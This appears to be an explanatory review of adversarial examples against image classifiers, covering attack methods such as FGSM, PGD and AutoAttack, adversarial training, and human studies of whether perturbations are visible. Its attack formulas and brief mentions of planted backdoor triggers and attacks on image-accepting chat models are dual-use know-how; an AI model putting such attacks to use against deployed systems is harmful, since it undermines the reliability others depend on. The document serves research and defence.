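# Adversarial examples: whether the changes are still imperceptible, and why neural networks remain vulnerable

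## What an adversarial example is and how one is found

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although its correct label stays the same. The university lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a photograph of a pig with a faint pattern of noise added by an attacker. A person still sees a pig, but the network now labels the picture "airliner". The difference between the altered picture and the original is called the perturbation.

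Attacks of this kind also work on speech recognisers, text models and malware detectors, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) records in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Most research concerns images, though, partly because they are easy to illustrate. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, say the subject is worth studying because attackers might exploit the weakness and because, even if nobody does, it is evidence that a model with excellent test results can fail under changes that ought not to matter.

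### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a widely used test set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. ImageNet has larger photographs in many more classes, and at the usual 224 by 224 pixels each one has 150,528 numbers. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for every class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the most probable class.

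The network's answer depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers that training adjusts. Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If that probability is 0.99, the loss is 0.01; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. For each parameter, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

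An attack uses gradients, as training does, but the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, and ordinary training software can compute it. The attacker then changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the loss.

### The two conditions, and how large ε is

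Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the standard definition. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that the network gives to class $c$. An attack looks for a $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

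The first condition is that the network gives the highest probability for the altered image to an incorrect class. An untargeted attack can produce any incorrect class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The second condition limits the size of the perturbation to ε, and an attack under such a limit is called norm-bounded. Neither condition measures human perception. The limit is a substitute for requiring that the correct label stay the same, and experiments on people are needed to test whether a given ε matches human perception.

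A norm is a rule for turning the list of pixel changes, $\delta$, into a single size. The formula is $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and two cases are the most common in the literature. With $p = 2$, it gives the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As $p$ grows without limit, it approaches the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value. The most common CIFAR-10 setting caps the L-infinity norm at 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 colour values may move up or down by at most eight of the original 255 steps, and all of them may change at once.

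Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves an image an L2 distance of $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74. A usual cap on ImageNet is smaller, at 4/255, but an image there has 150,528 values, so the L2 distance can reach $4/255 \times \sqrt{150528}$, or about 6.1. For comparison, two CIFAR-sized images of random noise are about 22.6 apart, based on the expected squared distance of 512 that Salvatore and colleagues give.

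When researchers cap the L2 norm directly, they use smaller distances, such as 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. But an L2 limit of 0.5 still lets an attacker shift a single colour value by half its range if the others stay unchanged, which the L-infinity cap of 8/255 forbids. Each limit allows perturbations that the other rules out, so a network that resists attacks under one may not resist them under the other.

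### The first reports

People were fooling learned classifiers well before deep networks became popular. NIST traces the theory to 1988 and the first attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to construct inputs that fool classifiers. One group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), studied deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples".

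Szegedy et al. (2013) looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that makes the network output a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Because solving this exactly is hard, they used the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong class, and searched for the weight at which the network's output changed to that class. They made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classify a random selection of photographs as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, less than two of the 255 steps between a pixel's minimum and maximum values.

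Random noise is much less effective at fooling a network than a computed perturbation, because the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Their computed perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%.

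### From one step to many

The search by L-BFGS was slow. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\nabla_x L$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient for each colour value, keeps only its sign, and moves the value by the full ε in that direction.

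Close to $x$, the loss changes by approximately $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope for value $i$. If each $\delta_i$ may be at most ε in size, every term is largest when $\delta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $g_i$, which is why the method uses only the sign of the slope. The loss then rises by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, a sum of thousands of small contributions. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this near-linear behaviour. An ε of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change an ImageNet network's classification. On MNIST they allowed a much larger ε of 0.25, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

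FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original image for the entire distance ε. Where the loss curves on the way, the step can end up somewhere useless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard remedy. It takes many small steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

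The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any image outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity cap, the projection clips each value to its allowed range. For example, if a colour value is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and ε = 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. PGD starts from a random point in that range, say 103. While the slope is positive, steps of 2 take the value to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the slope then turns negative because the other 3,071 values have also changed, the next step lowers the value to 106. Every step needs a new gradient, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

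The loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region, and each run of PGD climbs only one of them, so it could have missed much higher ones. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The peaks they found were far apart, but their heights were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

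### What the attacker knows, and transfer

Both methods need the gradient, and therefore the network's parameters. This is white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the model. In the black-box case, the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the probabilities the model returns, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Either way, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by trial and error, and recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

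An attacker can also work without querying the target model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) defines this transfer-only setting as one in which the attacker has full access to a substitute model but none to the target. The attacker computes a perturbation on the substitute and uses it unchanged on the target. If it fools the target too, the perturbation is said to transfer.

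Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed the effect in 2013. They trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set, so that the two had no training image in common. Perturbations made for the first network, scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, caused 43% errors on the second, where random noise of that size caused 2.7%. At their original, smaller size they caused only 5.9%. Transfer is real, then, but it usually takes a larger perturbation or succeeds less often than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss of strength on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to withstand attacks:

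| Seven-step PGD attack computed on | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

This network would have seemed almost immune if it had been tested only with perturbations from an ordinary copy. Researchers therefore normally judge a defence under white-box attack, where the attacker has full access to the network, even if real attackers would seldom have it.

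### Robust accuracy, and what AutoAttack adds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every permitted perturbation. In the study by Salvatore and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

Evaluators can't measure robust accuracy by checking every perturbation, because a single CIFAR-10 image, with up to 17 possible levels for each of its 3,072 values, has something like $10^{3780}$ permitted variants. Instead, they run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust there, because a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore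 only an upper bound on the true value.

The bound can be very loose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified two weak points in ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which the user may choose badly. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 model this happened for almost every pixel value. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, made the attack work again.

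AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

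Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but another model fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. That model's robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD, not far below its clean accuracy of 93.52%, and 0% under the version with the new loss. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. It remains the common benchmark, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences.

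### Training on attacked images

Since attacks are just a way of raising the loss, one can build them into training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of such adversarial training as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. For each image, find the permitted perturbation that makes the loss as high as possible; then choose the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as low as possible ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images and their labels). The inner maximisation is an attack and the outer minimisation is training. In practice the computer goes round a loop of three steps, which Mądry and colleagues set out in the lecture notes:

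1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image, usually with PGD, using the network's current parameters.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, keeping the correct labels.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the parameters would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

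The attack in step 2 must be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the idea practical in 2014, trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-attacked digits and cut the error rate on attacked MNIST images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large ε, a network trained on FGSM attacks can learn just the narrow set of images FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD. They trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven PGD steps of size 2, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

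Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes ten steps as common practice and puts the computation for each training iteration at nine times the ordinary amount. The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers.

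## What "imperceptible" means and what people notice

Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible because it stays within their chosen ε, but the word can mean three things. A perturbation is undetectable if people cannot tell altered images from unaltered ones better than chance, even when they look for a difference. An altered image is natural-looking if people who see it without the original do not suspect it was altered. A perturbation is label-preserving if people still give the image its original label, whether or not they notice the change.

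Suppose an attack covers a photograph of a horse with coloured grain. People can see the grain, so the perturbation is detectable, but it is label-preserving because they still see a horse. If the attack instead turns the brown stable door behind the horse green, the picture looks natural, and only someone who also has the original can spot the change. An extra pen stroke that turns a handwritten 3 into a neat 8 looks natural too, but it changes the correct label. Undetectability is the strongest of the three claims, because people who cannot tell which image the attacker altered have no reason to become suspicious or to change the label.

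An attacker who just wants the network to be wrong only needs people to still give the altered image its original label. If the image also has to get past a human moderator, it must look natural too. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a method for testing altered images on people, therefore defines the two requirements separately. The most common label people give must stay the same, and their average rating of how modified the image looks must stay within a set tolerance of the rating for real images.

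### Why a norm is a poor measure of what people see

A norm combines the changes to individual colour values without accounting for where they fall in the picture or what shape they make. For example, if a CIFAR-sized picture shows a fence with slats one pixel wide, alternately black and white, moving the picture sideways by one pixel turns every black value white and every white value black. A person still sees the same fence, but the L2 distance between the two pictures is $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4, the largest possible for an image of that size.

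The numbers for ordinary photographs are less extreme but still large. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measured two small photographs, of a dog and a horse, that fool a classifier after a slight shift or rotation. The L2 distance from the original was at least 15.8, more than 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, and at least one colour value had changed by 87% of its range. A norm-bounded attack could never produce these pictures, although people would hardly notice the change.

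Conversely, two images can look quite different but be a small distance apart, even when neither has been altered. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared MNIST digits and found a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of only 3.21, which was smaller than the distance between a digit and a copy of it with random noise added. The L-infinity norm does better in this comparison, because the 7 and the 9 differ by almost the full range from black to white in at least one pixel.

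Changes of the same measured size can also look very different depending on the picture. Grass already varies a lot from pixel to pixel, and this variation hides further changes, an effect called contrast masking. On a clear sky, the same changes show up as speckle. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 nevertheless allows each pixel to change by up to eight intensity levels in both cases. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a correction, the just-noticeable-difference map, which estimates the smallest change that people can see at each pixel. The estimate rises with the contrast around the pixel. The map also allows larger changes in blue than in red or green because the eye is less sensitive to blue.

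The pattern of a perturbation also affects whether people notice it. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) ran four attacks on pictures of cats under the same L-infinity limit of 0.05, about 13/255, and asked 127 people to rate pictures from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). For an attack that mostly makes smooth, low-frequency changes, 82% of the ratings were 0 or 1. For Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, the figure was 9%, probably because it lays large squares over the image. A smaller L2 distance doesn't always make changes harder to notice either. In a study with 165 people, *Exploiting Human Perception for Adversarial Attacks* (Quan, 2020) found that one attack reached much smaller L2 distances than another, but people were no less suspicious of its images.

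Sharif and colleagues also tested whether limiting the norm of a change at least ensures that people still label the image correctly. They asked 399 people to label small images, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw attacked images meant to mislead only the network, and a third saw images at about the same distance from the originals but meant to mislead people too. A team member made the third group's digits by hand in a photo editor. For that group's photographs, the team used the same attack as for the second group but steered it towards low rather than high structural similarity (SSIM), a standard score for how alike two images look.

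| Images and size of perturbation | Correct labels, unaltered | Correct labels, not meant to mislead people | Correct labels, meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Photographs, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Photographs, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The second and third groups saw perturbations of nearly equal norm but gave very different answers, so the norm cannot have measured what they saw. The photographs are weaker evidence about the limits in common use today, because their perturbations were much larger. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that perturbations within smaller limits may be unable to mislead people.

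Replacing the norm with another formula does not solve the problem. SSIM is 1 for identical images, but Sharif and colleagues got 0.89 for pictures of two different animals, 0.77 for a picture and a noisy copy of it, and 0.36 for the slightly transformed horse. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports SSIM and a learned distance score for perturbations of 8, 16 and 32/255. The paper describes none of them as imperceptible, since a low distance score does not show that people can't see the change. People can instead guide the attack through their preferences, as in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), where the search for a perturbation needs only a few rounds.

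### What people notice

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Hide and Seek* that few papers proposing an attack test it on people. They ran 20 published attacks, half of which alter the input to a finished model and half of which plant a hidden trigger in the model beforehand. Where an attack needed a limit on the size of the change, they generally used 8/255. They collected more than 1,500 questionnaire responses, covering both comparisons with the original and judgments of an altered image alone. Most of the attacks left changes that people could see.

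Not all older studies tested whether people could see the changes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, attacked handwritten digits by setting a few pixels, on average 32 out of 784, to full intensity. They asked 349 people whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. People named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels. Beyond that, accuracy fell to 71%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that people could not perceive the perturbation, but their questions tested only whether people could still identify the digit, which someone can do even after noticing stray dots.

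Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, did ask about visibility. They showed 35 people pairs of ImageNet photographs for five seconds and asked whether the two were identical or different. Some pairs were true duplicates. In others, one photograph carried an ordinary many-step attack, which continued until the network was 99% certain of a wrong class instead of stopping at a standard ε. In the remaining pairs, the attack changed only pixels in busy parts of the picture. To find these parts, the researchers computed the entropy of the grey values around each pixel,

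$$S = -\sum_{p} p \log p,$$

where each $p$ is the share of the neighbourhood that has a given brightness. The entropy is zero for a perfectly even patch of sky and high for foliage.

People called the ordinary attacked pairs identical less than half the time and the pairs with the hidden attack more than half the time, so the method clearly helps. But in Göpfert and colleagues' own statistical test, people called true duplicates identical significantly more often than pairs with the hidden attack. This contradicts their conclusion that people do not perceive the hidden version as different from the original.

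In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds, one at a time, and asked whether each was perturbed. Each person judged five versions of each of ten photographs, one unaltered and four attacked at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People almost always missed the perturbation at 1/255 and still did poorly at 2/255. They spotted it more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. The paper gives the exact rates only in a chart.

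The photographs were ImageNet-sized, and 4/255 is a standard limit for that size. So most of the time these viewers noticed perturbations that would count as small in many papers. But they had some help, because they saw examples of perturbed images beforehand, 40 of their 50 images were perturbed, and they could compare five versions of the same bird. People who are not expecting an attack would probably notice less.

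Other perturbations of the same size have been harder to see. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) concerns perturbations that people can add to their photographs to stop image generators from learning their appearance. Volunteers picked out the perturbed image 35% of the time at 4/255 and 60.8% of the time at 8/255. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

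A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, since a person who calls every image perturbed will catch every attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which describes an attack on chat models that accept images, gives both rates. Participants labelled 25 attacked and 25 clean images as "perturbed" or "clean". At 8/255 they caught 27.4% of the attacked images and wrongly suspected 6.9% of the clean ones. At 16/255 they caught 42% and wrongly suspected 2%. Participants missed most of the attacked images even though they were looking for them, but at 8/255 they still suspected attacked images about four times as often as clean ones.

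In a second test in the same paper, each participant saw 40 images perturbed by four attacks at 16/255. All the images were perturbed, but participants were told that exactly half were and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. The selection rates ranged from 30% to 84% across the attacks. These figures only rank the attacks and shouldn't be read as detection rates, because the average had to be 50% however visible the perturbations were.

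People were far more suspicious in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), where eight participants saw single images and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged clean images to be original 91.5% of the time, but did so only 11.5% and 19.2% of the time for images from two attacks that alter pixels directly. *Latent Transfer Attack* treats these numbers as a rough indication because the study was so small. Still, results vary too much between studies for any value of ε to serve as a threshold of visibility. At 8/255 alone, detection ranges from 27% to over 80%, depending on the attack, the images and what the viewers know.

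### How to show that people see no difference

Some of these studies treat a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. The *h-space* paper calls perturbations at 4/255 visually indistinguishable because 35% is so close to chance. If the volunteers had given 100 answers, a result of 35% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 44%. Sharif and colleagues judged an L2 distance of 6 to be a reasonable limit partly because accuracies of 93% and 89%, in groups of 25 and 38 people, did not differ significantly. Such a result can mean that the images look alike, or that the study was too small, or its participants too careless, to reveal a difference. Accepting it as proof therefore makes it easier to call an attack imperceptible on the basis of a weak study.

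An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher fixes a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then has to show that the true difference lies within it. Fazlija and colleagues recommend using two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that altered images score lower than real ones by more than the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that they score higher by more than the margin. The images count as equivalent only if the researcher can reject both hypotheses. With the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

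Suppose people rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the equivalence margin is 0.2. Real images get a mean rating of 0.90 and altered ones 0.75, a difference of 0.15. In a small study, the standard error of that difference might be 0.20. An ordinary test then finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.45), and an incautious researcher would call the attack imperceptible. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true difference could be more than twice the margin, and the equivalence test fails.

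Now suppose a much larger study finds the same two means with a standard error of 0.02. The ordinary test shows a clear difference, but the 90% interval, from 0.12 to 0.18, lies inside the margin, so the equivalence test also succeeds. People rate the altered images slightly lower, but by less than the researcher had decided would matter.

The result depends on the margin, and almost any attack would pass with a wide enough one. Fazlija and colleagues chose 0.2 after simulating many groups of participants to see how much the average rating of real images varied. They also exclude people who fail attention checks, because random clicking would give real and altered images similar ratings.

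Tests must include real images because people doubt those too. In Fazlija and colleagues' study of attacks without a norm limit, real photographs averaged only 0.59 to 1.03 on a scale with a maximum of +2. In the survey by Panebianco and colleagues, people who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher alteration scores to every kind of image, including the unaltered ones.

Passing an equivalence test shows only that the average scores are close. If 95 of 100 altered images score the same as real ones and the other five score one point lower, the mean falls by 0.05. That is well within the margin, but anyone inspecting those five might spot the attack immediately.

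## Perturbations that change what people see

Some perturbations within today's usual limits can mislead people, at least on small images and when the attacked network has had adversarial training. The labelling study by Sharif and colleagues had left this question open. Perturbations made against ordinary networks affect people much less, and researchers could measure the effect only by hurrying participants or forcing them to choose between two answers.

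### Brief glimpses and forced choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, attacked ten ordinary ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to transfer to another. They also gave the networks an extra first layer that blurs the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. They showed 38 people each image for about 70 milliseconds and asked which of two classes, such as cat or dog, it belonged to. The L-infinity limit was 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit and large enough to see.

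People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on clean ones. Any noise might cause that, so the researchers also tested each perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. In the cat-or-dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, neither answer was right. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance.

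The effect was modest. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment and estimate that aligned perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over flipped ones. People with unlimited time usually still named the original class. In a cat-or-dog test without a time limit, 50 people misclassified 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls, and some of that difference may arise because the perturbation hides parts of the animal.

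Veerabadran and colleagues' main experiments had no time limit and used perturbations of 2 to 16/255. In one, 389 people saw pairs of pictures made from the same photograph. Both might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. A general preference for the less distorted picture wouldn't make their answers change with the question.

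At 2/255, people chose the picture the attacker intended 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with the perturbation size ε and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points across the four sizes. But when people had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even at 16/255.

Forced choices can also make people and networks look more alike than they are. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and hardly more than chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. Veerabadran and colleagues ruled out some explanations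 of this kind by changing the question, but a two-point shift in a forced choice is still far from an adversarial example for people.

### Perturbations made against robust networks

The effect is much larger when the perturbation comes from a network made robust by adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked an ordinary ImageNet network and robust versions of it. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained.

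Untargeted perturbations from a robust network, with an L2 limit of 30, stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had little effect. When the robust network's perturbations targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The ordinary network's targeted perturbations did not steer people's choices. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on a very brief glimpse.

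An L2 distance of 30 is ten times the usual ImageNet limit, which was also the limit used in training this network. It is still well below the distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that an attacker with a limit above 20 can fool people just by pasting in another object.

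Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared their attack with simply blending the photograph with one of the target animal, and blending had no effect within the limit of 30. But blending spreads the change over the whole picture, so the comparison doesn't fully answer the objection about pasting. Perturbations from their best network had to reach an L2 distance of about 9, still three times the usual limit, before more than 10% of answers went to the target. Disrupting people's answers also took about twice as much perturbation as disrupting a separately trained robust network to the same degree.

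So robust networks respond to some of the patterns that people use, but they don't necessarily sort images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images to which two robust networks confidently gave different labels. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one network would label, say, a lion and the other a race car, and made 1,008 such images using pairs drawn from four networks. There was no limit on how far the images could differ from any photograph. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels.

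Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50%, because every answer matched exactly one of the two networks, but no network matched people much better than the others. Other people's majority answer predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

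### Invalid images and benchmark scores

The strongest evidence at a standard perturbation limit comes from CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the most robust model of its time, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They then asked whether people could recognise the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that the model got wrong under attack. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it had misclassified about 632 of these before any attack.

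Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and said whether their confidence was low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, served as a fourth rater. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid because their original class was no longer clear enough for people to recognise.

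In about 280 of the invalid images (39%), most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. These "deceptive" images clearly show something other than the original object. In one, a horse has become a dog. The other invalid images are "ambiguous" and show no clear object.

The three people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the attack caused most of their errors. But the validity test ignores how people labelled the clean versions, and some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The study is also small, and all its human raters belonged to the research team. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect at 8/255 in attacks on a defence that Fort had helped to design. In a demonstration with only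 two images, a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes mostly saw an attacked house as a road and an attacked sea as a mountain.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, close to the ceiling their scaling laws predict for networks. The raters labelled only the 2,629 images that had fooled the model, and got about 64% of them right. The estimate assumes they would have labelled all the other 7,371 correctly. Because the attack was designed to fool the model, the estimate measures how often people could still recognise the original object, not how accurate they would be under an attack designed to fool them.

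Removing the invalid images raises both scores:

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the attacked model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The gap between the model and people stays at about 17 points. Invalid images therefore explain most of the points people lose, but not why the model scores lower.

They still distort the benchmark. If a perturbed horse now looks like a dog, a model that labels it "dog" is marked wrong even though its label matches what people see, and a model can reach 100% only by labeling it "horse". The problem probably grows as models improve, since perturbations made against ordinary networks rarely change what people see. Evaluators can't fix this by deleting the same 727 images for every model, because AutoAttack computes new perturbations for each model, and a horse that looks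 like a dog after one attack may still look like a noisy horse after another.

Relabeling the images would work for the deceptive ones but not for the ambiguous ones, on which people may disagree. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) shows that such disagreement can be produced in many images. Its dataset contains 19,952 images generated near the boundaries between digits, such as 3 and 5, with 123,000 judgments from 246 people.

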